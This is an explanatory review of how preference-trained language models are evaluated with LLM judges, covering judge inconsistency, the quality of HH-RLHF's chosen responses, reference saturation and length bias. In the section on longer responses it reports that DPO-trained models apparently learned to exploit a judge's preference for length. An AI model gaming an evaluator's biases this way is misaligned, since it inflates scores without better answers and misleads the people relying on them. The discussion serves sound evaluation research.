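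GPT-4-Turbo's highest rate of cycles, 8.5%, occurred with three models of similar ability. Variants of DPO trained from the same starting model are likely to be similar too, and the differences papers report between them are often only a few points. But cycles can favour either method, so they partly cancel out over many prompts.

Gupta and Kumar emphasize that 33% to 67% of articles had at least one cycle, depending on the judge and the criterion. But eight summaries form 56 triples, so even a low rate per triple will affect many articles. A test with two methods and one reference has only one triple per prompt, so the rate per triple is the relevant one. Gupta and Kumar also found that removing the cycles didn't consistently bring the ranking of systems closer to the human one.

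Some cycles come from the judge favouring a response because of its position. Xu and colleagues found that judging each pair in both orders, instead of one random order, reduced GPT-4-Turbo's cycles by 17% to 44%. Some cycles remained even where position didn't affect the verdicts. Asking the judge to reason step by step first reduced position bias but increased cycles. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) also reports that step-by-step reasoning increased cycles while making the verdicts more accurate, so a low cycle rate doesn't prove that a judge is good.

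Xu and colleagues compared 20 models, with GPT-4-Turbo judging each pair of responses in both orders, and found no cycles in the overall win rates. Yet when they used each model in turn as the baseline, only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout. They attribute this instability to non-transitive judging. But averaging over prompts can also reorder models when the judge is perfectly transitive, as in the 100-prompt example, and their data don't separate the two causes.

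Their remedy, a tournament in which every model is compared with every other, addresses both. It raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard built on human votes, from 95.0% to 96.4% when both rankings were corrected for length. So a fixed baseline was already adequate for ranking 20 models of widely varying ability, but that is much easier than separating two variants of one method.

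## How good are the chosen responses in HH-RLHF?

A chosen response in HH-RLHF is the one a crowdworker preferred out of two written by early Anthropic models. If both were poor, the chosen one is poor too. When researchers had GPT-4 relabel a large part of the dataset, it picked the rejected response in more than a quarter of the pairs.

### How Anthropic made the dataset

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected two sets of comparisons from workers who chatted with a model through a web page. Each time the model replied, the page showed two responses, and the conversation continued from the one the worker picked. For the helpfulness set, workers asked for help with any text-based task and picked the more helpful and honest response. For the harmlessness set, they tried to provoke harmful answers,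 a practice called red-teaming, and picked the more harmful response.

Red-teamers picked the worse response, so if "chosen" means "better", it must label the response they didn't pick. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, fits this reading, since it describes the labels as marking the more harmless response. But a chosen response to a hostile prompt can still be harmful, because it only has to be less harmful than the alternative.

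Workers also recorded how strongly they preferred one response over the other. Bai and colleagues dropped the comparisons with the weakest preference, so the dataset has no ties. They weighted the rest equally, whether the preference was moderate or overwhelming.

Nearly all the responses came from models with 52 billion parameters, in three batches.

| Batch | Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
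|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A model trained to act as if example dialogues with a good assistant preceded every chat | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection-sampled | The same kind of model, with a preference model picking the best of several samples, usually 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | Models trained with reinforcement learning and updated roughly weekly for about five weeks | 22,000 | None |

The batches in HH-RLHF differ in quality. Anthropic's own preference models scored many responses in the online batch among the best. A test that draws on the whole dataset mixes these with responses from the first and weakest model.

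The helpfulness and harmlessness sets also reward different behaviour. Bai and colleagues found that a preference model trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance on the other. A judge whose instructions mention only helpfulness therefore applies the wrong standard to the harmlessness comparisons, which make up about 27% of the total.

### How reliable is one worker's choice?

Anthropic left "helpful" and "harmful" largely undefined and let workers follow their own intuitions. It also selected workers for the quality of their writing, on the theory that people who held interesting conversations would judge responses well. At one stage, about 20 people had produced roughly 80% of the data.

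Bai and colleagues later compared the workers' labels with those of Anthropic researchers on about 320 pairs and found about 63% agreement, which they call poor compared with similar projects. Random labeling would produce 50% agreement. If researchers and workers each recognized the better response three times out of four, and made their mistakes independently, they would agree 62.5% of the time. The sample may have been unusually hard, since Anthropic's preference model was several percentage points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

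Such mistakes reduce the chosen responses' lead over the model's usual output. With perfect labels, chosen responses could beat at most 67% of fresh responses from the same model. If annotators are right only three times out of four, no matter how close the two responses are in quality, that limit falls to 58%. Annotators probably make most of their mistakes on close pairs, where mistakes matter less, so the real limit should be between 58% and 67%.

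Accuracy was another weak point of the chosen responses. Anthropic told workers that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to check many facts. The workers often preferred responses with links that didn't work.

### Relabelling the pairs with GPT-4

Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, had GPT-4 choose the better response in each pair four times, without regard to the stored label. If GPT-4 picked the chosen response at least three times, they counted the pair as "same". The paper's definition of "opposite" is identical, evidently by mistake, and must be intended for pairs in which GPT-4 picked the rejected response at least three times. They called two-two splits "vague". They also set aside toxic pairs, pairs with an empty response and "repetitive" pairs, in which both responses were identical.

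The last column below gives "opposite" pairs as a share of "same" and "opposite" pairs together.

| Part of the dataset | Same | Opposite | Vague | Toxic | Repetitive | Empty | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 51,714 | 20,938 | 2,368 | 634 | 548 | 54 | 28.8% |
| Test: helpful, base | 1,706 | 539 | 72 | 18 | 2 | 4 | 24.0% |
| Test: helpful, rejection-sampled | 1,764 | 827 | 104 | 19 | 32 | 0 | 31.9% |
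| Test: helpful, online | 584 | 479 | 60 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 45.1% |
| Test: harmless, base | 799 | 485 | 116 | 903 | 0 | 4 | 37.8% |

With GPT-4 as the judge, a model that reproduced the rejected responses would win about 29% of comparisons with the chosen responses in the training set and about 45% in the online test subset.

The training row covers only 76,256 pairs, less than half the dataset, and probably only helpfulness pairs. Liu and colleagues also report a mixed test set, which they describe as combining all four test subsets. But its counts almost exactly match the sum of the first two test rows, with 3,475 "same" pairs against 3,470 and 1,376 "opposite" pairs against 1,366. The toxic share is 0.8% in both the mixed set and the training set but 39% in the harmlessness subset, so neither set can contain much harmlessness data.

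An "opposite" verdict doesn't prove that the worker was wrong. GPT-4 was instructed to value helpfulness and harmlessness equally, whereas each worker had judged only one of them, so some reversals must come from this difference. But the printed instructions always list the chosen response first, the position GPT-4 tends to favour. If Liu and colleagues never swapped the order, they probably undercounted the reversals. They hired three postgraduates to assess model outputs, but the annotation tasks they list don't include checking GPT-4's new labels.

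The online subset has the highest share of reversals even though its responses came from the best models. This makes sense if good responses are harder to tell apart. Bai and colleagues likewise found that their preference models became less accurate when both responses in a pair scored highly.

*REAL* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar idea. It represents each response as a list of numbers that captures its meaning, measures how similar the two responses in a pair are, and trains on the least similar pairs. People should mislabel these less often, because the difference is easier to see. In experiments with DPO, dissimilar pairs from HH-RLHF produced better models than random or similar pairs. The paper also reports that 30% to 40% of pairs in human-labelled datasets are incorrect or ambiguous. That range fits Anthropic's 37% disagreement but isn't independent support for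 it, because one of the sources cited for the range is Bai and colleagues' paper.

Another problem is that 903 of the 2,307 pairs in the harmlessness subset were classed as toxic. Liu and colleagues write that they used this category when the chosen response itself was toxic, as in one that told a user, "I think you need to get a new mom." But GPT-4 was instructed to decline to choose only when both responses were toxic or harmful. Under either definition, the chosen response in a toxic pair is unfit to serve as a reference.

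### What weak chosen responses look like

In one example in the DPO paper, a user asks, "Can you help me write an essay on the Civil Rights Movement?" In the chosen response, the assistant says, "I'm not sure if I can actually write an essay", offers to help the user think it through, and asks what the main points are, but provides no information about the movement.

The DPO model's response gives a paragraph of history, some of it wrong. It describes African Americans as the dominant racial and ethnic group in the United States at the time, and says the Civil Rights Movement helped bring about the Civil Rights Movement. It then offers to write the essay and asks whether the user wants a paper on the movement's history, causes or effects. The length limit cuts the response off at the start of a second offer.

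GPT-4 preferred the DPO response for its detail and its suggested topics. That is understandable, because a student could do more with its flawed paragraph than with the question in the chosen response. But Anthropic's own standard might favour the chosen response. Bai and colleagues print a human-written test pair in which a user asks how American presidential elections work. One response admits that it doesn't know and suggests a web search, while the other gives a fluent explanation with subtle errors. The admission of ignorance is the correct choice in the test. Anthropic's preference models strongly favoured the fluent explanation, much as GPT-4 favoured the flawed paragraph.

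Chosen responses can also contain errors. In another example from Rafailov and colleagues, the user asks what drew the United States into the Second World War. The chosen response correctly names the attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, but says it came a full month before the country officially entered the war. Congress declared war on Japan the next day. GPT-4 called the response "direct and accurate" and preferred it to a long, rambling answer from the DPO model. The chosen responses in two of the paper's three other dialogue examples also contain plain errors. One gives 7 plus 2 as 11, and the other calls J.B. Pritzker a co-founder of Hyatt, which dates from 1957, before he was born. Rafailov and colleagues picked these examples to illustrate the judge's behaviour, so the examples don't show how common such errors are.

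### Reward scores and length

Chang, Cheng and colleagues at Amazon (2026, *Rufus-Air*) scored about 76,000 HH-RLHF pairs with Skywork-Reward-V2, a much newer reward model. They were looking for prompts for the last stage of training a large open model, and compared HH-RLHF with two newer preference datasets after removing pairs with missing, empty or otherwise degenerate responses. Lengths are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

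| Dataset | Mean score, chosen | Mean score, rejected | Gap | Mean length, chosen | Mean length, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena Human Preference | 17.06 | 12.08 | 4.98 | 1,055 | 624 |
| HelpSteer3 | 9.60 | 2.95 | 6.65 | 439 | 373 |
| HH-RLHF | −4.23 | −8.41 | 4.18 | 79 | 73 |

The scores don't establish that even the chosen responses in HH-RLHF are worse than the rejected ones in other datasets, as Chang and colleagues warn in their caption. These are Bradley-Terry scores, in which only the gap between two responses to the same prompt matters, so zero has no fixed meaning and a negative score doesn't mean the response is bad. Differences in the prompts could account for much of the difference between datasets.

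Comparisons within a row are more reliable. The reward model scores the chosen responses in HH-RLHF 4.18 points above the rejected ones on average, so its rankings tend to match the workers' choices.

The chosen responses in HH-RLHF average 79 tokens, or roughly 60 words, which is less than a tenth of the average in the Arena data. A response of that length is often appropriate, but it is too short for a request such as an essay.

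The filter removed 32% of the HH-RLHF pairs, whereas Liu and colleagues found that only 0.8% of their training set was empty or repetitive. The filter must have been much stricter than their check, because it also removed 37% of the Arena data and 23% of HelpSteer3, so the 32% doesn't mean that a third of HH-RLHF is broken.

Chang and colleagues eventually chose HH-RLHF for training, but they used only its prompts, not its chosen or rejected responses. Their model wrote new responses, which the reward model scored.

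### Human judgements for and against

The labels in HH-RLHF record what people preferred, and the person judging each response had usually written the request it answered. Hired raters who see a stranger's prompt lack that advantage. Anthropic also released the data publicly, so outsiders could examine it.

Noisy labels can still be useful in large numbers, because training can average out mistakes across tens of thousands of pairs. A preference model that Bai and colleagues trained on the first two batches scored 86% on a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, on which people averaged 75%. A win-rate test benefits less from this averaging, because it uses each chosen response as the opponent for a single prompt. Adding prompts makes the average win rate more precise but doesn't improve the opponents.

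Some human comparisons also suggest that the chosen responses are easy to beat. Liu and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, an open model, with PPO four times, each time with a different reward model. Three annotators then compared the four models' responses with the chosen ones. The strongest model won 80% of comparisons, tied 18% and lost 2%. The weakest won 51%, tied 24% and lost 25%.

The weakest version's reward model ranked only 46.3% of the pairs in the cleaned mixed test set correctly, which is worse than guessing, yet the trained model still won twice as often as it lost. Such a poor training signal is unlikely to explain that lead. Alpaca-7B probably wrote better answers than the chosen responses even before preference training, though Liu and colleagues don't report that comparison.

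## How does the quality of the reference change the result?

If the reference responses are weak, nearly every method may beat them, and the win rate then no longer separates good methods from better ones. This problem, known as saturation, is a risk with HH-RLHF because many of its chosen responses are weak. References can also be too strong, so that nearly every method loses and the scores bunch near zero.

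### How saturation works

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a method that scores *d* higher than the reference beats it with probability σ(*d*). If method A scores 2.5 higher than a weak reference and method B scores 3.0 higher, A wins 92.4% of its comparisons and B wins 95.3%, a gap of 2.84 points before rounding. If the reference is instead exactly as good as A, A wins 50% and B wins 62.2%, so the gap grows to 12.2 points. The methods are the same in both cases, and B would beat A in 62.2% of direct comparisons.

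The gap shrinks because the curve σ flattens towards its ends. For a small difference in score δ between two methods with win rates near *p*,

$$\text{gap in win rate} \approx \delta\,p(1-p)$$

The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25 at a win rate of 50%, 0.09 at 90% and less than 0.05 at 95%.

Verdicts also vary less near the ceiling, since almost all of them are wins, and this makes a small gap somewhat easier to detect. But it only partly makes up for the smaller gap. The number of prompts needed per method is roughly

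$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{\delta^2\,p(1-p)}$$

The constants are for a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power). The test treats the two methods' verdicts as separate samples. By the full calculation, comparing A and B requires about 1,120 prompts per method with the weak reference and about 255 with the stronger one.

| Win rates near | Prompts needed, relative to win rates near 50% |
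|---|---|
| 60% or 40% | 1.04 times as many |
| 70% or 30% | 1.2 times |
| 80% or 20% | 1.6 times |
| 90% or 10% | 2.8 times |
| 95% or 5% | 5.3 times |
| 99% or 1% | 25 times |

Saturation therefore sets in gradually, and it costs little until win rates pass about 80%.

A weak reference pushes strong models' win rates toward 100%, where small standard errors can hide how hard the models are to tell apart. The first version of AlpacaEval used text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, as its reference. AlpacaEval's documentation lists GPT-4 at 95.3% with a standard error of 0.7 points, and a model trained with PPO on human preferences at 41.2% with a standard error of 1.7. GPT-4's score looks more than twice as precise, but in log-odds, the unit of Bradley-Terry scores, its standard error is about 0.16 and the PPO model's is 0.07. Converting win rates to log-odds spreads out the scores near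 100%, but it also enlarges their errors.

These calculations assume that the reference is equally weak on every prompt. If its quality varies, the gap between methods is smaller still for the same overall win rate. For example, if a method has a 75% chance of winning on every prompt, the factor is 0.19. If it instead always wins on half the prompts and wins half the time on the others, its overall win rate is still 75%, but the average factor is 0.125, and detecting a given improvement takes more than twice as many prompts. HH-RLHF mixes responses from several models, so its references probably vary in quality.

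### Twenty-two references compared

The calculation suggests that the best reference is about as good as the methods under test. Don-Yehiya and colleagues checked this on real models in a March 2026 study. They used 22 chat models and the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard-v2.0, which include 500 difficult user queries, such as programming and mathematics problems, and 250 creative-writing requests. Five judges each compared every pair of models on every prompt, making 866,250 comparisons in total.

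They used these verdicts to reconstruct what an anchor-based test would have found. For each model in turn, they kept only the comparisons that involved it and ranked the models by their win rates against it. They then compared this ranking with the same judge's ranking from all pairs and with a ranking from human votes on Chatbot Arena. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

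With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best anchor was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-strength model, with a τ of 0.957 against the all-pairs ranking. The worst was o3, the strongest model in the set, at 0.818. Of the 231 pairs of models, 5 were in the wrong order with Gemma 3 27B as the anchor and 21 with o3. Llama 4 Maverick, a weak model in this set, did almost as badly as o3, at 0.827. The plot of τ against the anchor's rank is an inverted U.

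The table shows how much the choice of anchor mattered for each judge.

| Judge | All-pairs ranking against human ranking, τ | Best minus worst anchor, against all-pairs ranking | Best minus worst anchor, against human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.495 | 0.139 | 0.191 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.514 | 0.191 | 0.210 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.419 | 0.190 | 0.305 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.429 | 0.147 | 0.229 |
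| Qwen3 8B | 0.333 | 0.130 | 0.181 |

Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the choice of anchor matters about as much as the choice of judge. Agreement between the all-pairs and human rankings varies by 0.181 across the five judges, and the effect of the anchor is at least that large for every judge. But this compares the range across 22 anchors with the range across only five judges, and a larger group usually has a wider range. Most anchors also did reasonably well. With DeepSeek-V3, the average τ against the all-pairs ranking was 0.901, with a standard deviation of 0.039.

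The paper's detailed results don't quite match this summary. For GPT-OSS 120B, the list of individual anchors implies a gap of 0.286 against the all-pairs ranking, while the summary gives 0.191. Both show the same general pattern, so the exact size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

The human ranking supports the finding about o3, which was the worst anchor for every judge, but it gives less support to the rest of the curve. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, Qwen3 235B was one of the poorer anchors by the all-pairs ranking (0.844) but the second best by the human one (0.571). The ranking it produced was even closer to the human ranking than the judge's own all-pairs ranking was. Some of this may be chance, since a few swaps among 22 models can change τ noticeably.

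A smaller replication on AlpacaEval is closer to the HH-RLHF case because it included some much older models. It used 11 models, 805 prompts and DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2 72B were the best anchors, each with a τ of 0.964 against the all-pairs ranking, which means one of the 55 model pairs was in the wrong order. Falcon 40B, a 2023 model and probably the weakest of the group, scored 0.600, with 11 pairs in the wrong order. The strongest models were poor anchors here too, but none was as poor as Falcon.

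### Prompts that separate two models

Extreme anchors do badly because many models get the same verdict against them. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model. Those prompts add the same loss to every other model's win rate, so they can't affect the ranking of those models.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues measure this with an anchor's informativeness, which is how often two models receive different verdicts against the anchor, counted over every prompt and every pair of models. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, informativeness was 45.5% for o3, 50.9% for Llama 4 Maverick and 61.1% for o3 Mini, the highest of all. Rankings tended to be more accurate with more informative anchors, and differences in informativeness accounted for about 59% of the variation in τ.

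These percentages are higher than an ordinary win rate would give, because the judge could call each result a tie, a slight win or loss, or a clear win or loss, and a slight loss counts as different from a clear one. If the judge can only name a winner and its preferences are transitive, even an ideal anchor separates about half of the pairs. For methods A and B in the earlier example, the share would be 50% with the equally good reference and 12% with the weak one, assuming independent verdicts.

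The share of informative prompts determines how large a test must be. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculated sample sizes for a sign test, which drops the prompts where two models receive the same verdict and checks whether one model does better on most of the rest. The table is for a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power.

| Share of informative prompts on which the better model does better | Informative prompts needed | Total with the best anchor (61% informative) | Total with o3 (45% informative) |
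|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 65% | 67 | 110 | 149 |
| 70% | 37 | 61 | 83 |
| 75% | 23 | 38 | 52 |

The first row is the most relevant to papers that report small gains. If every informative prompt were a win for one model and a loss for the other, a 55–45 split with the best anchor would be a difference of about six points in win rate. Detecting that difference takes over 1,000 prompts, more than Arena-Hard-v2.0 contains. In a simulation with 54% of prompts informative, a test that also uses the margins of the verdicts required 930 prompts, compared with 1,143 for the sign test.

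These numbers are not directly comparable with the 1,120 and 255 prompts calculated earlier, because the sign test compares the models prompt by prompt and is one-sided. A two-sided sign test would need about 27% more prompts in the first row.

Adding more prompts doesn't always make up for a bad anchor. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues increased the number of prompts from 50 to 750, the average anchor's agreement with the human ranking improved, nearly matching that of the all-pairs comparison at about 600 prompts. With o3 as the anchor, agreement remained far lower, even at 750 prompts.

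### How far this applies to HH-RLHF

The study ranks chat models with widely different abilities. Papers on preference optimization usually compare a few versions of one small model, so the study's values of τ don't show how often those papers rank methods wrongly. The reason for the inverted U still applies to those papers, because it depends only on how often the models beat the anchor.

A good anchor for one group of models can be a bad one for another. Don-Yehiya and colleagues stress that "mediocre" means mediocre among the models under comparison. By this standard, the chosen responses in HH-RLHF are a fairly good anchor for Pythia-2.8B. Wu and colleagues reported win rates between 50% and 60% for this model with both DPO and β-DPO, a range where the test is most sensitive and saturation isn't a problem.

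The same reference responses are less suitable for testing stronger models. The best PPO-trained version of Alpaca-7B already had a win rate of 89% with human annotators, counting ties as half, so a further improvement could add at most 11 points. Newer models are likely to start even closer to 100%, which makes the test less sensitive.

### References that are too strong

In 2024, AlpacaEval's developers replaced the reference, text-davinci-003, with GPT-4 Turbo to make the benchmark harder and closer to the state of the art. GPT-4 was already winning 95.3% of comparisons with the old reference, which left little room to measure improvement. The new reference makes it easier to distinguish between strong models but harder to distinguish between weak ones.

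A stronger reference would make small models harder to tell apart. On the old leaderboard, which used text-davinci-003 as the reference, Alpaca-7B won 26.5% of comparisons and the PPO model mentioned above won 41.2%, a gap of 14.7 points. Under the Bradley-Terry model, they would win about 1.7% and 3.3% against a reference as strong as GPT-4, a gap of 1.6 points. Detecting the difference would take about 160 prompts per model with the old reference and about 1,500 with the stronger one, almost twice as many as AlpacaEval contains.

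The model predicts real verdicts only approximately. In one check by Xu and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. The model therefore predicts the same 68% for GPT-4-Turbo against Claude 3 Opus, but it actually won 72% of the time. An error of this size would change the estimates for small models but would not remove the problem.

Tests of game-playing programs have the same problem. In *OptiArena* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether language models can improve algorithms, some programs play against opponents so strong that weak and competent programs alike win no games. For those games, the benchmark scores individual moves instead. In Connect 4, which has been solved, it counts how often a program makes an optimal move. Conversation has no list of optimal replies, so researchers who test chat models usually have to choose a weaker reference.

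### What a fixed reference saves

The main argument for a fixed reference is that it saves money and time. AlpacaEval's developers say testing a model costs less than $10 and takes less than three minutes. With a fixed reference, adding a model to a leaderboard of 20 takes one set of comparisons, while a full tournament takes about 20. Xu and colleagues propose repeatedly matching the new model with opponents close to its estimated strength. This takes about five sets and ranks models almost as well as the full tournament.

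Ranking models against a single reference can also be accurate enough. In *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) ranked 18 models with various judges and compared the rankings with Chatbot Arena's. When GPT-4-Turbo judged answers to Arena-Hard prompts, comparing all pairs of models gave a rank correlation of 0.94, and comparing each model only with an early version of GPT-4 gave 0.93. When the number of judgments was limited, using more prompts worked better than comparing more pairs of models on each prompt.

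Both results concern models that differ a lot. Gao and colleagues found that agreement with the human ranking fell sharply among models of similar strength. When GPT-4o judged answers to AlpacaEval prompts, agreement dropped by 25 points for pairs within about 40 rating points of each other on Chatbot Arena. A difference of 40 rating points corresponds to a win rate of about 56% in direct comparison, the kind of advantage many papers claim over DPO. The decline also appeared in tests without a fixed reference, so removing the reference would not fully solve the problem.

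AlpacaEval's developers checked the judge's verdicts against human ones, but they note in the documentation that this doesn't establish whether a win rate against a reference model is a good way to evaluate models.

An outside reference doesn't reduce the number of judgments when a paper compares only two or three methods. Three methods take three judgments per prompt either way, while two methods take two with a reference and one when compared directly. Direct comparison is also more sensitive: detecting B's advantage over A in the earlier example takes about 130 judgments directly, about 510 through an equally good reference, and about 2,240 through the weak one.

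Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise researchers with three or fewer models to compare every pair instead of using an outside anchor. Researchers comparing a new training method with a similar existing one should use the newly trained model as the anchor and draw no conclusions about pairs that don't include it. With four or more models, researchers who don't need a full ranking should test only the pairs that matter to their claims.

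For leaderboards, the advice is to choose a model of middling strength as the anchor, try it on a small sample first, and publish its informativeness with the results. The sample can be very small. With ten prompts and at least three models, the estimated informativeness of the 22 anchors correlated at 0.86 or higher with the figures from the full dataset. A researcher who plans to use HH-RLHF's chosen responses could run a similar check before training, by having the judge compare them with the starting model's answers to see whether that model's win rate is already close to 100%.

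## What does the judge reward besides quality?

Language-model judges tend to prefer responses that are longer, have more formatting, appear in a particular position or come from a model related to the judge. Such a preference distorts the ranking of two methods only if it helps one more than the other. But it can inflate both win rates even if it helps them equally, because the reference responses stay the same. A win rate of 55% against the chosen responses in HH-RLHF could mean that the model writes better answers or just longer ones.

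### Longer responses

The chosen responses in HH-RLHF are only slightly longer than the rejected ones. Yet when Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia-2.8B on these pairs with DPO, the model's responses were about twice as long as those in the dataset (*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*). Lower values of β gave longer responses.

That result is from early 2024 and a small model, but *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) still describes longer output as a direct result of training with DPO or reinforcement learning from human feedback.

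Park and colleagues tried to prevent it by subtracting a penalty of α per token from the reward. In the loss, the penalty becomes an extra term:

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l) + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)\big]$$

where |*y*| is the length of a response. If the chosen response is the longer one, the extra term is positive, the loss is already lower and the pair changes the model less. If it is the shorter one, the pair changes the model more.

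On HH-RLHF, the penalty made responses much shorter without lowering the win rate. GPT-4 preferred them slightly more often, though the difference was not statistically significant. In one run with β at 0.1, after two epochs (passes through the data), the penalized model had a higher win rate than standard DPO and its responses were almost half as long. This is evidence against the view that DPO beats the chosen responses only by writing more.

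Length may still explain standard DPO's early gains. Its win rate peaked within the first tenth of an epoch, when its responses were already almost twice as long as the SFT model's. Further training lengthened them but didn't raise the win rate. Park and colleagues suspect that the model quickly learned to exploit the judge's preference for longer responses and then learned little else. The curves fit that explanation but don't prove it, because content changed along with length.

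Park and colleagues also compared models whose responses were about equally long. With a low β and the penalty, the win rate was close to 20% better on HH-RLHF and close to 15% better on TL;DR than with standard DPO at a β of 0.5. The higher β also kept the standard model closer to its starting point, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

### Does the DPO loss itself favour length?

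In their 2024 paper on SamPO, Lu and colleagues argued that biased data are only part of the cause. The DPO score of a response is a sum over its *T* tokens:

$$s(y) = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t)}$$

where each probability also depends on the prompt and the preceding tokens. Suppose that training raises the log-probability of every token in the chosen response by 0.05 and lowers that of every token in the rejected one by the same amount. With β at 0.1 and 80 tokens in each response, the scores differ by 0.8. If the chosen response has 160 tokens, they differ by 1.2, although the change per token is the same. Lu and colleagues conclude that DPO overrates long chosen responses and learns too little from short, good ones.

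The loss partly offsets this, because the weight DPO gives the pair falls as the difference in scores grows, here from 0.31 to 0.23. But the weight applies to every token, and the longer response has twice as many, so the total push towards the chosen response is still about 1.5 times as large if the tokens all push in similar directions.

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so long responses are usually less probable than short ones. The DPO loss reacts more strongly to a change in whichever is smaller, the probability of the chosen response or that of the rejected one. They argue that this makes DPO favor long chosen responses most strongly. If changes are measured in log-probability instead, the loss reacts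 equally to both responses, and the remaining effect of length comes from the number of tokens, as in Lu and colleagues' argument.

LD-DPO gives less weight to the part of the longer response that goes past the shorter one's length. It produced responses 10% to 40% shorter than DPO's and scored higher on benchmarks including AlpacaEval 2. These results don't depend on the method's derivation.

Park and colleagues offer a different explanation for the growth in length. DPO scores had little or no correlation with length on the dataset's own responses, but length accounted for 30% to 46% of the variation in scores on responses the trained models wrote themselves. Park and colleagues attribute the growth to these scoring errors on unfamiliar text. Both explanations could be right.

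Later work found length bias harder to fix than the 2024 papers suggest. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) tested Park and colleagues' length penalty and a simpler one in iterative DPO, where a model trains repeatedly on its own new responses, but length fell only slightly. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work by Bu and colleagues (2025) in which two methods of removing length bias from reward models both lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators wanted the longer response.

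### How much length is worth to a judge

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, tested how the judge responds to verbosity by changing only the instructions to the tested models. They asked each model to be as concise as possible, gave it no special instruction, or asked for as much detail as possible. GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, and its own ordinary answer was always the reference.

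| Model | Concise | Standard | Verbose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% | 9.2% | 12.8% |
| Alpaca-7B | 2.0% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

One sentence in the prompt changed GPT-4 Turbo's win rate by up to 41 points, many times the gains papers usually claim over DPO. Not all of this change is bias, because a detailed answer can be more useful.

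Human raters and a GPT-4 judge had similar preferences in *Rethinking LLM-based Preference Evaluation* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024). The 25 human raters preferred GPT-4's detailed answers to its ordinary ones 61.6% of the time, but preferred its concise answers to the ordinary ones only 10.8% of the time. For the GPT-4 judge, the rates were 65.8% and 16.0%.

More recent measurements of length bias vary with the task. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue, reports a length bias of 17.3% for language-model judges and 12.9% for people. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), a judge compared 600 pairs of reasoning traces, the step-by-step work a model writes before its answer, and chose the longer trace less than half the time. Researchers therefore can't correct for length by subtracting the same amount from every win rate.

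### Predicting the verdict at equal length

Dubois and colleagues introduced the length-controlled win rate to estimate how often a model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. With a fixed baseline, it has the form

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\Big(\theta + \phi \tanh\frac{\Delta}{\text{sd}(\Delta)} + \psi\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

Here θ is the tested model's general strength relative to the baseline, and Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, divided by its standard deviation. The coefficient φ measures how much length sways the judge for this model. The last term accounts for γ<sub>x</sub>, the difficulty of instruction *x*, which the researchers estimate from all models on the leaderboard. The tanh function levels off, so making a very long answer even longer barely changes the length term.

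The corrected win rate is the average of the regression's predictions over all instructions, with the length term set to zero. Suppose that for some instruction the first and last terms add up to −0.4, φ is 1, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The regression then predicts a 59% chance that the model wins with the length term included, and 40% with it set to zero.

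The correction cut the range of GPT-4 Turbo's win rates across the three instructions from 41 points to 10. It also moved a Mistral model trained with DPO down eight places on the leaderboard, as its win rate dropped from 34.9% to 30.0%. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were less than half as long, rose 20 places as its win rate went from 15.8% to 30.2%.

Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena increased from 0.94 to 0.98. The increase narrowly misses significance at the usual 5% level (p = 0.07), and it was measured on models of widely varying ability rather than close variants of one method.

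Length correction is now common in papers on new training methods. *SP^2DPO* (2026) reports AlpacaEval results with and without it, and *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) uses a similar feature built into Arena-Hard-v2. Some papers use cruder corrections. *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025) multiplies the win rate by the length of GPT-4's answers divided by the length of the tested model's. A model that wins 55% of comparisons with answers half as long as GPT-4's would score 110%, so the corrected score can't be read as the share of prompts won.

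### Where length control fails

The regression needs answers of different lengths from each model. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, point out that if a model's answers are always longer than the baseline's, the data contain no cases of comparable length. The corrected win rate is then an extrapolation, and AlpacaEval doesn't check for this.

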